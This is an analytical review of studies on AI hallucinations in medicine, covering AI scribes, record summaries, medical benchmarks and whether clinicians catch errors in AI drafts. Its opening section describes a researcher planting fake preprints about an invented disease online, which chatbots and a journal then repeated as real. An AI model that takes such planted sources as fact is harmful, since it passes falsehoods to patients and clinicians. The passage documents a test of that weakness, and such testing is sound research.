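Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher in Sweden, posted material about an invented disease, bixonimania, on the internet, rather than putting the falsehood in the prompt as the Mount Sinai tests did. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two blog posts about the disease appeared on 15 March 2024, followed by two preprints on the academic network SciProfiles on 26 April and 6 May.

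The preprints contained plenty of clues that they were fake. Their lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that Smithsonian Magazine translates as "lying loser", and they included thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*. But they also had features that might make a source look credible to an AI system. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that she had invented a university and a human author and spread mentions of the disease across several sites.

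Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity presented the disease as real, Futurism reports. In 2026 ChatGPT described the disease to *Nature* as probably made up, then a few days later as real. Three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, according to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026). The journal retracted their paper after *Nature* inquired, aicentral reports.

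This demonstration gives no error rate. A viral thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania, but aicentral traces that number to OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day. Some chatbots might also have described bixonimania without the fake papers, since the models that Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested described diseases that had no papers at all. The *Cureus* article is better evidence that a planted publication can spread, because its authors cited the preprints.

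A search tool that accurately reports a fake preprint still gives a false answer. To avoid this, the tool would have to check whether the source is reliable, which should have been easy here because the preprint referred to the fictional Starfleet Academy.

### Frequency and severity

Allaf and Ozcan studied whether the models that hallucinate most also make the most dangerous errors. In May and June 2026 they asked five models without web search 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which contained something invented, such as a bracket system. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that the researchers thought could change treatment, such as describing a non-existent clinical protocol.

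Most of the difference came from citations. The 89.8% includes 78 answers that counted only because a database request had failed, so nobody knew whether the cited source existed. The middle column below leaves out unchecked citations.

| Model | Any hallucination | Without unchecked citations | Could change treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 50% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 64% | 11% |
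| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 79% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 16% |

Allaf and Ozcan conclude that frequency and severity rank the models differently. This slightly overstates the result, since only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o change places between the first and last columns. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 27 percentage points to 6, and a 6-point gap could be chance in a study of this size. In proportion, however, the gap grows, because the worst model's figure is less than 1.4 times the best model's in the first column (100% against 73%) and 1.6 times in the last (16% against 10%).

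Llama gave 10.8 citations per answer and Claude gave 3.0, so Llama had many more chances to cite something that doesn't exist. A hospital that chose between models on the overall frequency in the first column would largely be comparing how many citations each model gives.

The 13.0% figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined severity. They assigned it by type of error, and no outside clinician graded the answers. For example, they classed an invented bracket system as a waste of time, although an orthodontist who tried to use one instead of a suitable device would be making a clinical error. Other reasonable definitions gave figures from 11.4% to 43.6%, all well below 89.8%.

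Errors that could change treatment appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with a planted falsehood and in 1.8% of answers to other questions. The coding rules made much of this difference inevitable, because an answer could count as describing an invented protocol only if the question contained a falsehood. The models also tended to make serious errors on the same questions. The same rules partly explain this overlap, but it is still a reason to doubt that a second model would reliably catch the first one's mistakes.

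*RxScribe Bench* (2026) shows the ranking change more clearly, and in newer models. The models read Indian outpatient prescriptions with no planted errors, and the benchmark counts fabrications over about 600 runs per model.

| Model | Fabrications about medicines | All fabrications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 1,366 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 1,837 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 2,211 |
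| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 1,771 |

GPT-5.6 had the second-fewest fabrications overall but the most about medicines. Most errors about medicines concerned the generic name, which wasn't on the prescriptions, so the models had to infer it. Counts alone can mislead here too, because a wrong generic name for a vitamin matters less than one for a blood thinner.

### How artificial the tests are

Omar and colleagues argue that a model's failure to question an invented finding, such as a high serum neurostatin, matters for real patients because false details mislead models "whether those errors are intentional or accidental". Accidental errors are common in medicine, where people misspell drug names, copy old diagnoses forward and paste results into the wrong chart.

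Some evidence supports the reply. Of Allaf and Ozcan's questions, 25 were realistic clinical questions with one false detail, and 20 asked directly about the invented thing. Errors that could change treatment appeared in 24.8% of answers to the realistic questions and 29.0% of answers to the direct ones, so making the questions more realistic made little difference. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also found that models went along with illogical requests about drugs even when they had the knowledge to see the flaw.

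Tests that leave out information can be even more realistic, because a scan could fail to upload to a hospital's system. A student at Carnegie Mellon University asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini medical questions that depended on images, but left out the images. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases, drawing on assumptions about the patient's demographic group (Sapio, 2026, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*).

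The objection is still partly valid, because most errors in real records involve real drugs, diseases and findings recorded in the wrong place. A model with good medical knowledge can reject serum neurostatin without knowing anything about the patient, but it would need information about the patient to reject a false entry of type 2 diabetes. In this respect the tests with invented items are easier than real records, so a failure is more informative than a pass. GPT-5's 7.67% with a warning doesn't show that the same warning would help it catch the false diabetes entry in the arthritis patient's notes. To catch it, the model would have to notice that she takes no diabetes drugs and that her blood sugar results, if the record contains any, have always been normal.

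## Audits of AI-written notes and record summaries

Audits of AI scribes and summary tools have found false entries like that diabetes diagnosis, along with wrong drugs, denials of symptoms the patient had reported, and examinations that never took place.

### How a false history arises

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts. (One product wrote two notes per consultation, and none of the patients was real.) These are some of the errors they found:

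| Kind of error | In the consultation | In the note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misheard drug | The patient takes ibuprofen for period pains | Nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
| Filled gap | The answer about allergies is inaudible | An aspirin allergy |
| Reversed negation | The patient's knees are swollen and red | No swelling or redness |
| Assumed examination | On the telephone, the doctor says they can't examine the patient | A physical examination describing the rash |
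| Proposal recorded as done | The clinic still has to arrange an ECG | An ECG performed that day |
| Wrong relative | The patient's grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother had cancer |
| Missed correction | The doctor suggests a thumb splint, then changes to a wrist brace | Thumb splint applied |

The scribe that wrote "nifedipine" worked from audio, so the error probably came from speech recognition. A reader would have little reason to doubt the drug name, since many patients take nifedipine.

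The false allergy and the false examination have a different cause. Clinical notes usually have an allergy line and an examination section, and a model trained on such notes tends to fill them in even when the consultation didn't cover them. The false allergy could have been dangerous, because the patient had chest pain and doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack. The products also invented names and sexes. They recorded one patient, whose name was inaudible, as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy, and another, who gave his name as John Smith, as a 32-year-old woman. A scribe connected to the patient's record could take the name from there, but the record wouldn't show whether the doctor examined a rash.

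Searching the transcript won't expose the ECG or thumb splint errors, because someone mentioned both during the consultation. The scribe was wrong about whether they had actually happened. Consultations are full of options and corrections, but the note should contain only what the doctor decided. In another case, the scribe recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

Abbreviations cause similar trouble in written sources. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool that advised primary care clinicians in Nairobi on their notes. The tool expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". Evaluators found hallucinations in 50 of its 1,469 responses (3.4%), and 14 of the 50 involved misidentified drugs or wrongly expanded acronyms.

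A model can also infer a plan or a reason that nobody gave. In a government test described in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), AI scribes added blood tests and a therapy referral that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated record correctly stated that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication, but invented the reason that the disease was getting worse. The patient had tolerated the starting dose of metformin, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether the diabetes was worse. The invented reason might lead the next doctor to treat the patient differently.

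### From sentences to notes

The most detailed count comes from Asgari and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write notes on 25 mock consultations in each of 18 runs, for a total of 450 notes. The instructions differed between most runs.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
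| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major, average per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. That is fair for any single error, but the average note contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a doctor who checked only whether each sentence was true would have missed most of the major errors.

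Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negations, 33 mixed unrelated topics and 20 supplied a cause that nobody had stated. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These percentages add up to only 37% and match whole numbers of errors only as shares of all 191 hallucinations. If the team calculated them that way, the plan contained 40 of the 84 major hallucinations, or nearly half. Errors there are a particular concern because colleagues and patients use the plan to decide what to do next. Most of the negations were also in the plan, where they contradicted what the doctor had said.

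The notes averaged 29 sentences. If errors were independent, about 35% of notes that long would contain at least one hallucination, and about 17% a major one.

The independence assumption is wrong here, because one run produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. In that run, the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. Calculating that run separately from the other 17 lowers the estimate from 35% to about 31%. The true figure can't be above 36%, because those 54 hallucinations were spread over only 25 notes, and it would be below 31% if errors also clustered within notes in the other runs.

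None of these figures is a product's error rate, because the 18 runs include the failed experiment with separate facts and one run in which clinicians wrote the notes. The instructions made a large difference. The model that produced 54 hallucinations produced only 3 in 25 notes when given a fixed output format and detailed style rules. In another comparison, the team dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death" and added practical rules, such as always recording whether the patient has drug allergies and leaving a problem's status as "unknown" if nobody mentioned it. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1, although the drop in hallucinations could be due to chance. The team also refined its prompts on the same mock consultations it used to score them, so the best prompts would probably do somewhat worse on new consultations.

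### Scribes in clinics and in a government test

At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe with real patients in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the 7,545 notes it drafted. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports hallucinations in 11.5% of the rated notes and omissions in 18%.

The survey defined hallucination narrowly. It had a separate category, "accidental inclusion", for things somebody did say but the scribe misattributed or included by mistake. Doctors found these in 9.3% of notes. One error in the study was an anxiety drug that belonged to the patient's spouse. Asgari and colleagues would probably count many such errors as hallucinations. Together, the two categories affected at most 20.8% of notes, the total if no note had both.

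Doctors scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. Nine notes (2.5%) had a hallucination that scored 4 or 5. Errors that scored 4 included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor hadn't planned.

Each doctor rated their own notes, typically about four hours after the visit, without a recording to check them against. Doctors know better than any auditor whether they did an examination, but they may not remember whether the patient mentioned poor sleep. The doctors had also volunteered to try the scribe, and most rated fewer notes than the project team had asked for. The 11.5% figure is therefore probably an underestimate, even under the survey's own definition.

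The Ontario test compared products instead of notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes that the vendors sent back. The Auditor General of Ontario went through their comments on the 20 scribes that the agency approved:

- 9 fabricated information, such as a finding of "no masses" when nobody had discussed masses
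- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed
- 17 missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes

Nine of the 20 scribes (45%) fabricated something in at least one of their two notes, so between 22.5% and 45% of all the notes contained a fabrication. The results are worrying because the conditions favoured the vendors. They produced the notes on their own premises and could have run each recording several times and submitted the best attempt, although they had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes. Accuracy made up only 4% of the approval score, with no minimum, so a scribe that scored zero for accuracy could still have passed.

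Fox and colleagues found at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes they examined, counting omissions and misplaced text as well as hallucinations. The rate ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across the three products. The overall rate falls to 24.8% without invented identities and dates, many of which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided.

AI models did most of the checking in that study. One model proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of those, a third settled disagreements, and 618 remained. One clinician, who was also an author, upheld 20 of 21 remaining errors, and another with no part in the study upheld 12 of 12. But both clinicians also judged that every error they saw from those the models had rejected was genuine. Either the models were too strict, or clinicians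 tend to accept any proposed error they are shown.

### Summaries of long records

In a preprint from August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a summary tool from Epic, a medical records software supplier, across a seven-hospital group. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool used 5.8% of the available notes on average, and an automated detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims in its summaries as hallucinations.

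The detector split each summary into single claims and checked each one. The researchers developed it on 30 summaries, tested it against physicians' judgements on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671. In the test it agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims, which leaves nine disagreements. If the detector made errors at the same rate elsewhere, the true hallucination rate would be about 8.7% if all nine were false alarms and about 14.8% if all nine were missed hallucinations. Because the test covered only 295 claims, sampling error widens this range to roughly 6% to 18%.

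Even that range may be too narrow, because the 295 claims came from only five summaries. If the detector handles some kinds of patient badly, five summaries could easily have included none of them. And if about 12% of claims are hallucinations, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with the physicians 88% of the time, so 97% agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

Yesil Science overstates the finding by calling the flagged claims fabricated, since a claim can also be flagged because a date is slightly wrong or the detector made a mistake. Still, the summaries averaged about 60 claims, so even a true rate of 6% would mean three or four unsupported claims in a typical summary.

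The 5.8% figure may matter more. An earlier version of Epic's tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) of input and output combined, according to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. That is about 6,000 English words. The tool read only hospital discharge summaries and doctors' notes from emergency departments and outpatient clinics. Many notes repeat one another, so a summary doesn't need them all, but a tool that reads about one note in 17 can't establish that something is absent from the record. It might write "no known drug allergies" because the notes it read didn't mention any, even though a note it didn't read describes a severe reaction. A detector that compared the summary only with the notes the tool had read would miss this error.

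The tool was also inconsistent. The researchers compared 385 pairs in which it had generated a summary twice, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Some differences may be harmless changes of emphasis, but others could change what a doctor learns about a patient.

Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted hallucinations per summary instead of per claim. GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency visits, and 42% of its summaries contained hallucinations, most often in the plan. This is probably a better result than the rate of 11.79% per claim, which comes to about seven flagged claims per summary at 60 claims each. Most errors in the emergency summaries were also minor. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, errors by GPT-4 and an older model averaged 0.57, and only three scored 4 or more.

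### Errors in notes written by people

Doctors' own notes contain errors too, so AI notes should be compared with the notes they would replace. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, made this comparison for 97 real visits. All five authors had worked for Suki, which makes the AI scribe they tested. For each visit, the scribe wrote one note, and a specialist who hadn't been present wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two clinicians rated both notes without knowing which was which. They found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

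The gap in hallucination rates is hard to interpret. Raters recorded only whether a note contained a hallucination, so an invented allergy would count the same as invented small talk. The AI notes were more thorough and less concise, and a longer note has more sentences that can be wrong. Only one physician in each of five specialties wrote the human notes, so the 20% rate reflects the habits of five people, none of whom had met the patients. Doctors writing up their own visits would remember things the recording missed, but they might also be tired and working from memory. Raters preferred the AI notes overall, by 47% to 39%, despite the extra hallucinations.

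A study by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American military veterans, was much less favourable to AI. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five standardised visits. Thirty raters who didn't know the source of each note scored the human notes higher in every case. The scores cover qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, so the study doesn't give a hallucination rate.

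Palm and colleagues used a version of the same scoring instrument and found almost no difference in overall quality, with physicians scoring 4.25 out of 5 and AI 4.20. The Veterans study is stronger evidence about scribes in general, because it tested 11 products and the vendor's study tested one. However, the instrument may be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which the scores two people gave the same notes had a correlation of only 0.07, which is close to no agreement.

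Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write the notes in one run, and found slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than in GPT-4's notes. They also argue that their best prompts beat human writers, citing an earlier study that counted an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But a different team did that counting, so the difference could be due to how strict the reviewers were.

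Results for record summaries are similar. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians reviewing summaries of simulated records found 11 inaccuracies in the AI versions and 12 in those written by clinicians. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* describes a study of 100 hospital stays in which physicians' summaries were as likely as AI summaries to contain hallucinations, although the AI summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies. The researchers suggest that physicians sometimes included true information that was missing from the notes. If so, checking summaries only against the notes is unfair to physicians, who have other sources of information that the model lacks. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that senior doctors in a pilot at NYU Langone Health flagged more inaccuracies in AI drafts than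 in physicians' summaries.

On this evidence, AI drafts contain hallucinations as often as human notes, or up to about one and a half times as often. The evidence on omissions is mixed, since AI notes had more of them in some studies but were more thorough than human notes in another.

### Why the rates differ so much

These are the main rates for AI-written documents:

| Study | Rate | Share of | Who judged |
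| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% | Sentences | Two doctors with the transcript |
| Taylor | 11.5% | Notes | The treating doctor, from memory |
| Bodanki and colleagues | 11.79% | Claims | Automated detector |
| Palm and colleagues | 31% | Notes | Two clinicians with the recording |
| Fox and colleagues | 31.3% (any failure) | Notes | AI models with the transcript |
| Kornblith | 42% | Summaries | Reviewers |
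| Auditor General of Ontario | 45% | Products | Medical professionals in a procurement test |

The largest differences arise because some rates are per sentence and others are per note. The lowest rate in the published range given in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, 1.47%, is Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence. Per note it would be around 31%, about the same as in two of the other studies. That match is partly a coincidence, because Fox and colleagues counted omissions and Asgari and colleagues' figure excludes them.

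Reviewers' standards also have a large effect on how many notes are found to contain errors. Fox and colleagues had the same AI model review the same possible errors in 115 of their notes under two instructions. The strict one told it to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. The lenient one told it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with at least one error was 27.8% under the strict instruction and 96.5% under the lenient one. When a model from another company did the review under the strict instruction, the share was 54.8%.

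A reviewer's standard depends largely on how they treat reasonable inferences, such as recording folic acid that a patient takes but nobody mentioned. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which the share of flagged material fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers counted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. Both figures are valid, but a hospital that wants to prevent injuries might accept the lower one, while a lawyer who needs to know what the patient actually said would want the higher one.

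Strict reviewing also changes which errors appear to be common. A reviewer can check whether a drug is in the transcript, but must judge whether a missing detail belonged in the note. The AI reviewers confirmed 24.6% of possible fabrications but only 6.1% of possible omissions. As a result, omissions made up 23.1% of confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers.

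The number of errors reported also depends on how the notes are reviewed. *MedAgentBrief* reports that doctors who gave feedback on 100 hospital summaries written by an AI agent noted hallucinations in only 2%. They were treating patients at the time, and a busy doctor is likely to report fewer errors than someone paid to check every sentence.

Error rates differ between products, but by less than they differ between reviewing standards. Under the strict standard, the worst of Fox and colleagues' three scribes had failures in about twice as many notes as the best, while changing the reviewer's instruction more than tripled the share of notes with an error. To compare two scribes, a hospital therefore needs the same reviewers to apply the same standard to notes on the same consultations. Even then, the ranking may depend on the standard, because two of the three scribes changed places when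 the reviewer was more lenient.

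## Experiments on whether clinicians catch errors in AI drafts

Hospitals rely on clinicians to correct an AI draft before signing it, but few experiments have measured how well this works. In those experiments, clinicians corrected about 80% of some kinds of error and about 25% of others. They often edited a draft but left the error in it.

### What a reviewer has to do

To correct an error, a reviewer must suspect that a sentence could be wrong, recall or look up the truth, and compare the two. Most errors that get through are probably ones the reviewer never suspected. In an experiment by Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, emergency physicians in Seoul took a median of 32 seconds to finish a note from an AI draft. At that speed, a doctor can look up only what seems doubtful. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text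 Systems* (2026) similarly argues that busy clinicians review an AI scribe's note less deeply when it looks "good enough".

| Error in the draft | What might raise doubt | Where to find the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methotrexate 150 mg a week for arthritis | The dose is ten times too high | The reviewer's own knowledge |
| A history of diabetes the patient never had | Nothing in the sentence | The record, or the patient |
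| No mention of a penicillin allergy | There is no sentence to doubt | The transcript, or memory of the consultation |

A plausible error is harder to notice than an odd one because the reader's medical knowledge doesn't rule it out. Kornblith's reviewers found an emergency summary that called a patient a former smoker when the patient was a former drinker who had never smoked. Another summary gave a positive result for a HINTS examination, a bedside test that helps to detect stroke in dizzy patients, when the result was negative.

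A reviewer can find omissions only by starting from the source, so it helps to know what scribes usually leave out. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that they most often omitted patients' social circumstances and worries, normal findings, and symptoms that patients had described, and it advises clinicians to check for these in particular.

### Discharge papers in a children's emergency department

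*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 preprint that provides the most direct evidence from real patients. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. Staff either assembled the child's discharge document from standard templates or edited a draft from an AI model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing, but they corrected the two main kinds of error at very different rates.

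| Error in the AI drafts | Corrected | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported additions | 18 of 22 | 82% | 61–93% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 6 of 22 | 27% | 13–48% |

The Wilson intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But they assume the errors were independent. If the model repeatedly misread the same abbreviation, or a few clinicians reviewed most of the drafts, the uncertainty is greater than the intervals show.

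Yesil's explanation for the gap is that doctors notice claims the chart doesn't support but skim past plausible phrases. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and once the software has written out one of these, the reader no longer sees the ambiguous abbreviation. But clinicians may also have deleted some unsupported additions as unnecessary without realising they were false, in which case 82% overstates how often they recognised an error. They may also have noticed some wrong expansions and left them in because they seemed harmless.

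Nobody rated any discrepancy in the final physician-facing records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but only 58 of the 117 records began as AI drafts, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could still be as high as about 5%. The result also doesn't show whether the model made no serious errors or the clinicians removed them. The trial's main outcome, how well families understood what they had been told, was almost identical in the two groups.

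### Why edit counts do not measure safety

Clinicians edited 83% of the drafts but did not correct 20 of the 44 errors in the table. If a hospital had tracked only edits, the 83% figure could have suggested careful review. The hospital also would not have known whether the ten unedited drafts had no errors or several each.

The amount of editing is no better as a measure. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, many studies of AI-drafted messages use edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn the draft into the final text. Correcting "daily" to "weekly" in a methotrexate prescription takes four character changes, or 0.2% of a 2,000-character summary. A doctor who rewrote the opening paragraph for style might change 20% of the text and still miss that potentially fatal dosing error.

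To calculate a catch rate, a reviewer has to find the errors in the unedited draft and then see which remain in the signed version. That takes far more work than counting edits, so hospitals would probably have to check only a sample of drafts.

### Replies to patients' messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured catch rates by giving doctors drafts with known errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation. Four of the replies contained an error:

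- a misspelt drug name
- out-of-date guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to a summary by epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the errors and only one physician dealt with all four. Only five caught the error in the ketoacidosis reply, which was potentially the most dangerous. With so few participants, though, the difference between five catches and seven could easily be chance, so the experiment can't show which error was hardest to notice.

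For each of the four replies, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent the draft unchanged. Since 13 to 15 missed the error, another four to eight must have read the draft closely enough to improve its wording but still sent the error to the patient.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This remains a guess, because the experiment had no comparison group that saw more errors. If they are right, physicians may do worse in practice, where dangerous errors are presumably rarer than four in 18 drafts. But doctors may also read more carefully when a real patient is waiting for the reply.

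Clinicians also ignore most drafts in practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts overall. Such low use reduces the number of errors that can reach patients, but perhaps not in proportion, because clinicians presumably discard the drafts that look wrong and use the ones that look right, including those with plausible errors.

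### Whether omissions are harder to catch

Physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. These results don't support the idea that reviewers find omissions hardest to catch. But a patient's message is usually short, so a doctor can compare it with the reply in seconds. Checking a summary of a 300-page record for a missing allergy takes much longer, and the experiment provides little evidence of how often doctors would succeed.

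The difference is much clearer when AI models do the reviewing. Fox and colleagues made 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error. They had an AI judge score both notes against the transcript, using eight designs that varied the instructions, the form of the answer and the number of attempts. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judge scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the error was an omission, it did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. When the judge saw one note at a time, as in normal use, no design reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than complete ones.

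The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this procedure detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. It still missed most of the notes with omissions, so a hospital can't rely on software to find them. The procedure might also help doctors, who could list the patient's allergies and current drugs before opening the draft and then check it for each one.

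Omissions may also make up a growing share of the errors as models improve. In a 2026 study of summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, physicians found omissions in 25 of 100, far more than contained hallucinations, according to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*

### Hospital summaries in New York

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of the NYU Langone pilot in which senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries, which another doctor had already edited.

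The study covered 100 hospital stays, each with one summary by the patient's own clinicians and one by a tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Residents (doctors in training) spent ten minutes reading a patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each summary. They didn't know which summary the AI had written. On average they changed 31.5% of the AI summary and 44.8% of the human one.

Senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions, also without knowing who or what had written them. In 129 of 200 comparisons they saw no difference in confabulations, the study's term for false or invented statements. They preferred the human summary on this point in 52 comparisons, though only slightly in 43 of those, and the AI summary in 19. They found the AI summaries more complete.

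Small and colleagues conclude from the lighter editing that the AI summaries were better. That may be partly true, but doctors will also make fewer changes to text that merely reads well, and the extra confabulations suggest this happened too. William Small told Becker's Hospital Review that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct".

The study can't confirm this, because nobody counted the errors before editing. The AI drafts may have contained more errors, in which case the residents could have caught the same share in both kinds of summary. The residents also didn't know that a machine had written the text, unless they recognised the style, so trust in AI probably explains little of the difference. Trials of diagnostic advice test this automation bias more directly.

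Small and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit may also have let more errors through. The older models couldn't read a whole record at once, so the tool had to work from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround.

### Emergency notes in Seoul

In the study by Song and colleagues, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians then scored all the notes, including the AI drafts before and after editing, from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been produced.

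| Average score | Written by hand | AI draft | AI draft after editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The physicians' edits made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. Correctness fell by only 0.07 points, and it was the measure on which the three raters agreed least. Because the raters saw every AI draft six times, the researchers also ran the analysis using only each rater's first look at a case, and the drop was no longer significant. The edits probably did little damage, but they didn't make the drafts measurably more correct.

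The average can hide useful corrections. An audit of the 50 drafts found one confabulation, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. All six had written up the same patient by hand earlier in the session, so they were unusually likely to remember what had happened, which may have raised the catch rate. One error is far too few to show that experience matters.

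The audit also found six omissions. In the handwritten notes for those cases, the physicians had left out the same item 21 times out of 36. Song and colleagues infer that the missing details were minor. That seems likely for most of them, although several doctors can also leave out the same important detail.

### Linking each claim to its source

Links from a draft to the original notes should make the draft much faster to check. NYU Langone added them after its pilot, so a doctor can click on a statement in a summary and see where it came from.

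*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, is the best trial of a tool with such links. Duke Health built Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record and attaches a citation to each claim. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff each completed ten tasks, such as preparing a case for a cancer meeting, five with Scout and five with the record alone. They were told to verify Scout's output. Senior physicians then scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them.

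Participants averaged 6.03 minutes per task with Scout and 9.67 minutes without it, a reduction of 37.6%. With Scout, accuracy was 0.20 points higher (confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61) and completeness was 0.84 points higher. This is good evidence that staff can work faster with such a tool without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

The trial is much weaker evidence that links help people catch errors, because it compared Scout with no AI at all rather than with a version of Scout without links. It also does not report what share of Scout's errors participants caught. If Scout's answers were mostly right, participants who never opened a link could have scored just as well as those who opened every one.

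Participants rated their own performance 4.8 points out of 100 lower with Scout, although the evaluators did not rate it lower. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of information they didn't find themselves. This doubt might be useful if it leads people to check the information.

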